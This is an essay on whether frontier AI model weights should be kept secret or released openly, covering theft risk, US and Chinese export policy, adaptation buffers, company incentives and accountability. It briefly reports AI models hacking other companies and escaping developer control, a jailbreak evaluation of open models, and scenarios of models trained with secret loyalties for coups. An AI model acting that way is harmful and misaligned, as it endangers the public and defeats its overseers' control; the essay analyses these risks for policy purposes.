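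The record also lacks secrets that nobody has uncovered and thefts that nobody has discovered, and there is no good way to tell which omission distorts it more. Studies that start from a fuller record are therefore more reliable than a list of well-known stories. Kemp looked at centrifuge development across twenty countries, and Glitz and Meyersson had the Stasi's useless reports as well as its successes.

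Attempts to build nuclear weapons are fairly well documented. By common counts, about thirty states have at least explored the option and ten have built a bomb. Many of the others lost interest or gave way to pressure, so their failure is weak evidence about whether secrecy works. Iraq did try hard, spending most of the 1980s on enrichment, partly with a method that the United States had declassified decades earlier. It lacked industrial skill more than information, and still had no bomb when the Gulf War ended the effort in 1991.

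Most states that acquired a technology despite serious secrecy had strong scientists and industry of their own, as the Soviet Union did. China today is much more like the Soviet Union of 1945 than like Libya or Iraq. History therefore gives little reason to expect that secrecy could permanently keep China from advanced AI, but some reason to expect that it could delay China.

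## If secrecy may fail, should the models be released openly?

Even if secrecy can only delay China, publishing American developers' best models makes sense only if a delay that ends in theft is worth nothing, or if the benefits of release outweigh the value of the delay.

### How much delay an imperfect secret gains

Suppose that a closed model would otherwise stay out of China's reach for six months, but that there is a 70 percent chance of theft, after two months on average. The expected delay is then

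0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 months

Publishing the weights would give no delay at all. So secrecy gains about three months here, even though it will probably fail. If *p* is the chance of theft, *t* the average time before it happens and *L* the lag without it, the expected delay is

(1 − *p*) × *L* + *p* × *t*

The time gained by secrecy is close to zero only if theft is both nearly certain and nearly immediate, as in Andreessen's story of nightly downloads. With a 95 percent chance of theft after two weeks, secrecy would gain less than a month.

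A government that plans around the average of 3.2 months will usually have less time, however, because in this example China waits the full six months in 30 percent of cases and about two months in the rest. If power companies need four months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, they will finish in time in the 30 percent of cases without a theft, and in a few of the others.

The months gained by secrecy give defenders time for repairs. They are also valuable if the model speeds up its owner's research or if a military crisis occurs during that time. They help little if the developer just sells the model and nobody prepares, or if the weak points are old industrial systems that nobody can replace in half a year.

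Secrecy also keeps the weights from the rest of the world. In the example, everyone else goes without them for six months to delay China's access by 3.2 months, so the rest of the world loses nearly two months of open access for each month of China's delay. This loss is a better objection to secrecy than the claim that it achieves nothing. It is smaller for people who can pay to use the model through its developer's servers than for those who need the weights themselves.

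But publishing a model can't be undone, whereas a company that keeps one closed can still publish it later, perhaps because tests have found it harmless or because a rival has released something similar. This is a reason to wait while the risks are uncertain, though a company that profits from waiting may always find some uncertainty to justify further delay.

### Who else would get the model

A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself. Publishing the model would give it to criminals, small extremist groups and weaker states, few of which could have stolen it from a well-guarded company. For anyone worried about misuse as well as about China, this is the main objection to the argument that models should be published because China may get them anyway.

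Hackers use open-weight models. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. That doesn't show how much the model helped. Chinese state hackers also ran a large campaign with Anthropic's closed model in 2025, but Anthropic could see what they were doing and cut them off. Open-weight models may also have weaker safeguards. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) cites an evaluation using jailbreaking prompts in which a DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests and the American models tested answered 8 percent.

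The largest models need expensive hardware, which keeps out some attackers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at one byte per weight it would fill about 20 of the Huawei chips described earlier, which would cost roughly $400,000. An amateur can't afford that, but a crime syndicate with the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for one operation could buy the chips or rent them by the hour.

A developer can reduce the danger by leaving some abilities out of the published model. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, thinks removing such material from training is a good compromise but says no method eliminates the risk. Anthropic also mentions research on "modular" training as a promising way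 to make open-weight models safer. If these methods improve, developers could publish most of a model's abilities and hold back the few that would do the most harm.

### The case for openness

The best arguments for open release do not depend on China stealing anything.

Anyone with a model's weights can trace how it reaches an answer, retrain it to see which safeguards can be removed, and repeat an experiment on the same model years later. A customer of a closed model can only send it questions, and the developer may change or withdraw it at any time. The files released with the weights can also show what a model was built from. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten launched Japan's largest model in March 2026, partly with government money, and people who looked at its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it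 on DeepSeek V3.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* compares this scrutiny to open-source software, which many programmers can inspect and repair. The comparison is only partly right, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads code, and old copies of a published model stay in circulation after someone finds a flaw. But that doesn't make closed models safe by default. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, points out that the most instructive incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, involved no open weights.

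Open weights also protect customers against their suppliers. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. A business can adapt a model to its work and keep using it if the supplier raises its prices. Universities can use models they could not afford to train. For an allied country, independence may matter most. The June 2026 order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers within a day, and no government could have done that to people who had already downloaded the weights.

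Open models also bring influence, because countries that can't build frontier models have to use someone else's. Many have chosen Chinese ones because they are cheap, good and freely available. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, runs on Alibaba's Qwen, as does a model that the Japanese government helped to fund. In October 2026 Chinese models took the top three places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open models would leave other countries to lead in them.

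Finally, defenders may need models as good as the attackers' and without the refusals that developers impose on closed models. A security team testing its own network has to ask a model for the same things an attacker would. The letter argues that open models let many such teams find and fix flaws at once.

Anthropic accepts much of the letter, including its points about access, competition and customers' control, but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, Dario Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with ordinary materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He is probably right that the balance differs between fields, since a software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight. Openly releasing a model that is good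 at hacking could therefore be reasonable even if it would be reckless to release one that is equally good at virology.

Most of these benefits also don't require the newest model. The letter advises organisations to save frontier models for the hardest problems and use smaller, cheaper ones for everything else. A university can learn a great deal about how models work from a year-old one. An American company could therefore provide most of what the letter asks for by publishing models some months after their first release, which is close to what Khosla was willing to accept in 2024. Few have done so. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that American companies keep even their trailing models closed. Delayed release is less useful to outsiders who want to find a model's faults while millions of people are still using it.

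### Using the delay to prepare

If secrecy only delays the spread of a dangerous ability, the delay can be used to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when models with that ability become widely available.

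Toner's argument depends on the difference between tracking the most advanced AI at any given time and keeping one fixed ability, such as help with making smallpox, from terrorists. To do the first, a government can concentrate on a few companies with enormous data centres, because the cost of building the best model keeps rising. The second is much harder because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. If training a model costs $100 million today and efficiency triples each year, training an equally good one will cost $1 million in a little over four years. Running the model also gets easier, and Toner writes that often only a couple of years separate a task that needs a world-class computing cluster from one that a good gaming laptop can handle.

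She asks readers to imagine that bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could watch only enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Attempts to keep a fixed AI ability secret forever would become similarly intrusive and still fail.

Toner wants governments to use the buffer to prepare for attacks, and doesn't conclude that developers should publish everything now. She thinks it isn't enough for opponents of controls to show that controls will fail, because the danger remains. Against cyberattacks, governments could train the operators of power and water systems, pay for defensive tools built with the best models, and plan for recovery. Against biological attacks, they could monitor orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and expand disease surveillance. She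 says she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas as sketches.

Better forecasts and tests can lengthen the buffer by starting preparations earlier, and limited secrecy can lengthen it by delaying the date when the ability is everywhere. Toner therefore approves of companies keeping frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. She argues that defences should be built quickly because secrecy is temporary, and that immediate release would eliminate the time to prepare.

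Developers of open-weight models can also create a buffer. According to Ding and Anderson, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview for the same purpose, although it kept the weights private.

The buffer ends when any developer publishes a sufficiently capable model, so no single company controls how long it lasts. If a Chinese developer reaches an ability six months after the American leader and immediately publishes its model, the public has that ability within six months, whatever the other developers do. An American company can avoid shortening the buffer by keeping its own model secret, but that secrecy can't extend it much beyond six months unless it also slows the Chinese developer.

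Six months may also be too short, because replacing old software in hospitals and power stations can take years. Toner concedes that the buffer could be too brief, or the preparations too difficult, to prevent severe attacks. She limits her argument to misuse by people, so it does not cover competition between states at the frontier or AI systems that escape human control.

### Building resilience instead of restricting access

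Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical of restrictions. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that attempts to stop the spread of AI will fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They would focus mainly on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whichever models attackers have.

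They also argue that restrictions make society brittle. If a country relies on attackers not having a model, a single leak removes that protection everywhere. Defences against the attacks themselves, such as email filters and browser warnings, still work after a leak because they stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Restrictions also concentrate AI in a few companies, so one failure can affect everyone who depends on them.

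Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which also published Narayanan and Kapoor's, notes that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. These efforts worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is physically scarce. The supply of chips might similarly limit who can train frontier models, but it would hardly limit who can run a model that anyone can download.

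*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) takes a position between these views. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability that has spread to a given extent. The paper agrees that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that controls obstruct good uses as well as bad ones. But it presents adaptation as a complement to controls, not a replacement.

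Restricting access while repairing defences seems more convincing than open release. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that defences are necessary either way, since every secret model will eventually have a public equivalent. But the argument that secrecy leaves a society brittle applies to one that does nothing except restrict access. A society that restricts a model for six months and repairs its software in the meantime is better prepared for a leak than one that publishes the model first. The remaining disagreement is political, because a government that treats secrecy as a solution may never pay for the repairs, which would waste the delay.

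### A protected lead and the danger of a race

Some advocates of secrecy also want the delay because a country that is well ahead can slow down for safety. If the United States leads by six months, an American developer could spend three months testing or repairing a worrying model and still be ahead of China. But if China receives every model as soon as it exists, any pause gives away the lead. On this view, developers can pause for safety without losing the lead only if the weights are secure, and publishing the weights would make that impossible.

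The argument assumes that whoever has the lead will use it for safety. No American company has a six-month lead of its own, because its American competitors are only weeks behind and would take its customers if it paused alone. To use the national lead for safety, the companies would have to slow down together, by agreement or on government orders. Otherwise, a protected lead might only make the leading country richer and stronger. If theft is likely, even a coordinated pause is risky. In the earlier example, a government that planned to spend four months on safety would probably lose its lead halfway through.

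Secrecy could also make the race more dangerous. In a 2025 paper, *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the usual reason for racing is self-defeating. That reason is the overwhelming military power that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner. If it would, China has good reason to fear an American project and might go to war to stop it. A race would also leave less time to make sure the system stayed under human control, and would give whoever controlled it dangerous power at home. Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer to hold back if each could trust the other to do the same, so they recommend ways to verify an agreement.

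Toner wrote her essay partly in reply to another 2025 paper, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects. If one state seemed about to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals could hack the project or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. Because every state knows this, none would try to get too far ahead. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

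It is doubtful that such deterrence would be stable. Nuclear deterrence rests on weapons that each side can count, but it would be hard to say how much progress in AI should provoke an attack. A rival that knows little about a secret project may overestimate it and strike too early, or underestimate it and never strike. Very good security could add to the danger, because a state that can steal its rival's models has less reason to destroy the data centre that produces them. If the rival's security reaches SL5, the state may have no option left but sabotage.

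The chance that secrecy will fail is not an argument for publishing weights. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want stricter protection of weights, to keep dangerous models from terrorists, and Katzke and Futerman want verified limits on development. Publishing a frontier model would give every developer that is behind a better starting point for the next one, which might speed up the race. Sharing information about the projects could calm it. A government could tell a rival how large its projects are, what their models can do and which safety rules they follow while still guarding the weights, but the rival would have to believe it.

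### American policy on weights

The United States tried to control the export of weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes a new rule that required a licence to send abroad the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the rule did not cover open-weight models. A developer who needed a licence to send a model's weights to a foreign data centre could therefore publish them openly without one.

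The threshold could also rise. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. The officials who wrote it accepted part of the argument for openness, that there is little point in guarding a model once the public has one as good. But they judged quality by training compute, a measure that would have become less accurate as developers learned to do more with fewer operations.

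The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). For about a year afterward, Washington was more concerned with chips than with models. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models was, according to The Next Web, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Anthropic objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the ability that worried the government. The Next Web observes that the open-weights letter made much the same argument a month later, saying that restricting one kind of model takes the ability away only from people who follow the rules.

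The proposals to ban Chinese open-weight models have a different purpose. They would keep foreign models out of American companies, not American models out of foreign hands. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered four measures in 2025:

- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List
- issuing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using their models
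- allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using the government's powers over supply chains against the models

Officials who wanted to avoid regulation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of them had left, and the release of Kimi K3 revived the idea. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called a categorical ban imprudent and compared it to an earlier proposal by Senator Josh Hawley.

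The letter was a response to this pressure. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers access to compute and shared training data. Just Security points out that it never mentions China. On 22 July, two days before the letter's date, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI later signed the letter anyway, according to Willison, but Anthropic did not.

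Anthropic instead published its own statement, in which Amodei denied ever asking for a ban. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would address neither of the dangers he worries about, because China's army could still use the models and the ban would be unlikely to stop terrorists. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, and would use tests to determine which models are dangerous.

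Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* goes further and proposes allowing a model onto the American market only if it passes tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This would work for companies, which governments can inspect and fine. It would do little to stop a criminal from downloading a model that failed the tests, unless the developer waited for the results before publishing the model. Amodei therefore says testing would have to be global and include China, and he thinks China might agree because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

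So far the government has chosen milder measures. Its August 2026 framework provides for cooperation with developers before a release, and officials were negotiating limits on Chinese models separately, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in customer service, and one government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. As of November, the administration had not restricted or punished the Chinese developers.

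### Beijing's hesitation

China's government also faces the choice of whether models should be released openly. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, cooperation and sharing. Many observers took this as an endorsement of open weights. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks they overlooked Xi's next point, which was that AI must remain secure and controllable. He concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

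Open release has served China well. Webster lists several benefits: developers around the world build on Chinese technology, users of Qwen may buy Alibaba's cloud services, and start-ups attract investors and staff. Cheap open models also undercut the large American companies. A developer short of chips can't serve many customers itself, so it loses less by letting them run the model on their own machines.

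The dangers have not yet changed Beijing's mind. Webster doubts that Chinese officials fear dissidents with AI models, because the government already watches the country's internet closely. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for a crackdown. In July, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

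The draft export rules followed on 16 October. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or architecture if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities. ChinaTalk finds that no Chinese model released by then had reached the first threshold, which is five times the compute used to train the largest of them. Four had passed the second, including Kimi K3. The top-ten condition is vague enough to cover many more, since the draft doesn't specify a ranking and counts popularity as well as ability.

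Yet the draft exempts technology already in the public domain, for instance through open-source release. ChinaTalk notes that this gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final. For new releases, the ministry has mentioned "automatic authorization" but has not given all the details. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that exporters must register until the rules take effect, and that a social media account linked to state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal.

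Beijing therefore seems to want a say in each important release without ending open release. Chinese companies may withhold weights before any law requires it, as Alibaba did with its newest flagship model. Countries that have built their national models on Qwen could keep the versions they have but might lose access to better ones.

### What strong Chinese open models change

When Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that closing American models would only hurt the United States and its allies, his company, Meta, published the best open-weight models. If Meta had stopped publishing them, the public would have lost its main alternative to closed models. By 2026 anyone could download Chinese models a few months behind the American frontier, so American secrecy now keeps only those last few months of progress from the public.

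This makes an American release less useful to both the public and criminals, who already have something nearly as good. China also learns little from an American model that is no better than its own. An American company could therefore, with little extra risk, release a model that only matches the best Chinese open one and give customers and allies an alternative to Chinese technology. But releasing a model well ahead of the Chinese ones would give away the months of lead that secrecy protects.

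A company that follows this rule has to compare the models ability by ability. Kimi K3 is much weaker at hacking than at building web pages, so an American model with the same overall score could be far better at hacking than any model the public had, and publishing it would help attackers a great deal. The company also has to compare its model with ones that people can download. If Beijing starts to hold back its best models, American developers will no longer be able to say that the public already has the same abilities, even though the public will then need American open models more.

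## Do AI companies and governments share the public's interests?

Companies and governments will mostly follow their own interests when deciding whether to publish a model, so how far the public can rely on them depends on how often those interests match the public's. As before, we assume that the developer is American and the rival state is China.

### What each party gains and loses

Keeping a model secret lets its developer charge for access, choose who uses it and limit what outsiders learn about it. If China stole the model and passed it to Chinese companies, they could compete with the developer by selling the same model for less. But if Chinese intelligence kept the stolen model to itself, the developer might hardly notice, which weakens its incentive to pay for defences against spies. Publishing the weights gives up much of the revenue from selling access, so it suits companies that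 make their money in other ways or whose models wouldn't sell well anyway.

A secret American model gives the US government a military and intelligence lead. The government can also direct a few closed developers more easily than thousands of people with their own copies of a model, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. But it can lose its lead to theft without knowing. With open release, it gives up both the lead and the control but gains influence over countries that build on American technology.

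China's government would lose the most from perfect secrecy. It might even prefer stealing a model to having it published. A published model would be free to obtain, but anyone with the chips could run it, whereas after a theft India, Japan and China's own citizens would still not have it.

A secret model gives the American public some protection, since criminals can't download it, and the public may share in the safety or wealth that a national lead brings. But people pay the developer's prices and know only what it chooses to tell them. Theft is probably the worst outcome for the public, because a foreign army then has the model while Americans still have to pay for it and may never learn that it was stolen. Open release gives the public control of the model but also a greater risk of misuse.

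People in other countries have differing interests. A hospital in Kenya may want cheap weights that no supplier can withdraw, while people in Taiwan may care more about keeping a strong hacking model from the Chinese army. Chinese citizens already go without the leading American models. If their government stole one, it could use the model to read their messages and improve its censorship. An open model would give citizens a tool that the government doesn't run, but the government would have the same tool and far more chips.

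All five parties want to prevent accidents and the worst kinds of misuse. An engineered virus would cross every border, and a model that escapes its developer's control can attack anyone, as Hugging Face found out in July 2026. But they don't all have the same reason to pay for prevention. Suppose that another month of testing would cost a developer $500 million in sales and prevent $5 billion of expected harm. Ignoring what customers lose by waiting, society should want the delay. If the developer would bear only 5 percent of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, the delay saves it only $250 million, so it does better to release the model now. In general, a precaution that costs *c* and prevents harm *H* pays for the developer only if

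*s* × *H* > *c*

where *s* is the share of the harm that falls on the developer. Society gains whenever *H* is larger than *c*. Laws that make developers liable for damage raise *s* and bring the two closer together.

On other matters, the parties' interests conflict outright. A ban on Chinese models would protect American developers from price competition, so their customers would pay more. Either government could use a strong model to watch its own citizens, and a military advantage for one country threatens people in the other. Companies and officials may also prefer that nobody check their work.

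### What the advocates stand to gain

Zuckerberg was open about Meta's interest in his July 2024 letter. He wrote that Meta's business wasn't selling access to AI models, so releasing Llama didn't undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, the way Meta already depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. An AFP report in The Star, *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), gave the doubters' explanation that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field by giving away a powerful model.

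Meta's enthusiasm for open models has varied since. In July 2025 Zuckerberg said the company might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (2025). Meta then kept its Muse Spark model closed. In August 2026 it returned to open releases with the smaller Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta may give away models when it can't win by selling them, or it may have become more worried about the risks in 2025. Its behavior is consistent with both explanations.

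Closed developers gain when the government restricts their rivals. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied Washington for help against large-scale distillation. Such help would protect the companies' sales and might also preserve the American lead over China. Investors have stakes on both sides. Khosla's firm put money into OpenAI, while Andreessen Horowitz has backed the open-weight developer Mistral and many start-ups that would rather not pay a closed supplier. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it benefits from open weights and from loose export controls.

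None of these motives shows that an argument is wrong. Zuckerberg said that a thief could carry a model out on a small drive, and whether that is true depends on the size of the file, not on Meta's finances. A motive matters more when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Hearing a claim should multiply a listener's odds that it is true by *a* / *b*, where *a* is the chance that the speaker would make the claim if it were true and *b* is the chance that they would make it if it were false. If Meta would be equally likely to praise openness either way, *a* / *b* is 1, and its praise shouldn't change the listener's odds in either direction. A listener who discovers the motive should therefore go back to the other evidence instead of adopting the opposite view.

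People are more believable when they argue against their own interest. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese models even though it would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. His opposition is better evidence of what he thinks than his support for limits on distillation.

### Zuckerberg's case against concentrated power

In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that secrecy would fail. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on 10 August 2026, he argued that secrecy would be dangerous if it worked, because a few people would control superintelligence.

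He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, a single owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their systems. He also doubts that any single AI system could be good for everyone, since people's values conflict and the system would have to favour some over others. He considers the "most dangerous scenario" to be one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

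Contrary to what the lawyer example assumes, access to the same model doesn't give people equal power, because the model's usefulness also depends on how much compute they can afford. Zuckerberg himself proposes free versions for everyone and an auction for those who want more. A company with 10,000 times as much compute as the tenant it is suing could examine many more precedents and test many more arguments, even if both used the same weights. Wide access would still help the tenant, who may have no lawyer now.

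The essay also relies on unequal power against criminals. Zuckerberg expects the police and other defenders to stay ahead because they will have more compute and sometimes better models. He proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models during training so that it can fix important systems before release, and he accepts that the government might need "some period of advantage". This is a sensible precaution against hackers, but it means that the government, whose possible tyranny he also warns about, would always have the newest models before the public.

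"Everyone" doesn't quite include people in China, either. Zuckerberg supports export controls on chips because they slow foreign laboratories, but those controls also limit what Chinese citizens can run. On other issues he sides with openness against his American competitors, defending distillation as learning from what anyone can observe and opposing restrictions on foreign open models.

Many replies to Mark Zuckerberg's essay concerned his motives. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* described the future in the essay as mainly good for Meta. The consultant Jeremy Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called it "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". The marketing publication PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising", although Meta's advertising brought in $59.36 billion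 in a quarter. Zuckerberg promises personal agents with a mode in which even Meta can't see what people tell them, but according to Axios, Meta's current policies let it train on nearly every conversation people have with its assistant.

Other critics addressed the argument itself. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agreed that open-source AI is important for defence but thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable, and called for a pause.

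Zuckerberg's answer to the problem of control is that many AI systems with different owners will check one another. How well this works depends on how different the systems are. If three independently built models each have a 10 percent chance of turning against their users, the chance that all three do so is 0.1 percent. If they are three copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, the chance is still 10 percent. Open weights could increase variety because people can retrain them, or reduce it because most people build on the same few free models.

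Zuckerberg accepts that no one person, including himself, should decide on releases. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria and check each release against them. But he controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

### Secrets kept from the home public

Keeping AI development secret to stop China from learning about it may hide more from Americans than from the Chinese government. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and *AI 2027*'s main author, argues this in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best people at every mental task. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from most of Congress but not from Stalin. Harry Truman learned the details only after he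 became president in April 1945.

Kokotajlo guessed that an AI ability typically existed for three to nine months before a company announced it. He expects companies to wait longer with AGI because they would fear a public backlash, competitors and being shut down. A few dozen people would then have to judge in a hurry whether the system was safe, and they could consult few outside experts because each one might leak. He thinks they would probably end up trusting a system that didn't share their goals. If the system did obey them, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

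He once opposed openness because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind when he concluded that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening. This reasoning is more convincing for China than for American competitors, which have no intelligence service and might learn a lot from an announcement.

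*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains why outsiders might notice nothing. Anyone can test a model that a company sells, but outsiders can't test one that it uses only internally, for instance to do AI research. Progress from better software also requires no new data centres, which outsiders might see. In the paper's illustration, using AI to do research raises the yearly gain in the efficiency of a company's algorithms from threefold to ninefold, so the company makes a normal year's progress in six months. If it stayed silent for nine months, the top of Kokotajlo's range, its methods would become about 5.2 times as efficient before anyone else heard of it, compared with about 2.3 times (3^0.75) at the normal pace.

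*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that most regulatory duties begin when a company releases a model to outsiders, and that companies have to disclose very little about models they develop and use internally. A developer that keeps its best model to itself, as the SL5 Task Force expects some to do, might therefore face less scrutiny than one that sells an ordinary chatbot.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, a coup failed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. If AI systems did the work of those soldiers and officials, a small group could do without them. Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways this could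 happen:

- A head of state or company could openly build AI systems that are loyal to one person.
- Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army or government later adopts.
- A few people could have sole access to a model that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy.

They want developers to train models to refuse such requests, let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful abilities.

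These scenarios involve systems more capable than today's, and nobody has good evidence of how likely they are. Companies don't always hide their best models, either. Anthropic, for example, publicly announced Mythos Preview. But the danger of sole access grows with the gap between the best model and the next best, and secrecy is meant to widen that gap. Some security measures also reduce the danger. For example, RAND recommends at SL3 that at least two people approve every change to sensitive code, so an executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty would need an accomplice.

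### How well have voluntary promises held?

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026, it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its precautions. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that stopping alone could leave less careful companies in front and make the world less safe.

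That may be correct. But competition was already fierce when Anthropic made the promise, and a company will nearly always have a competitor close behind. A company that will pause only when it has a comfortable lead is therefore unlikely to pause when competition is strongest. Anthropic announced the change openly and promised regular reports on risk, but the public could do nothing to hold it to the old commitment.

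In September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He thought the evaluators were well chosen and the work valuable, but that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

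### Guarding the weights while disclosing the facts

A company can be accountable without publishing its weights. Kokotajlo, who wants much more openness, would still keep the weights from terrorists. He proposes that companies publish the scores of their best internal models and a "safety case", a written argument for why the public is not in danger, and let employees criticise it publicly. He thinks China's spies already know most of what this would reveal.

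He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models that a company uses internally. A rival could recruit one of these researchers and collect answers for distillation, and none of them could use a model kept on SL5's isolated network. Publishing scores and safety cases carries much less risk, so a company could begin with those.

Stix and colleagues suggest telling fewer people. Before a company starts to use an advanced model internally, it would describe the model's abilities, test results and safeguards to selected government agencies and cleared staff. In return, the government might help with security or energy. Limiting disclosure this way protects secrets better, but it leaves the public dependent on officials who may want the model for themselves.

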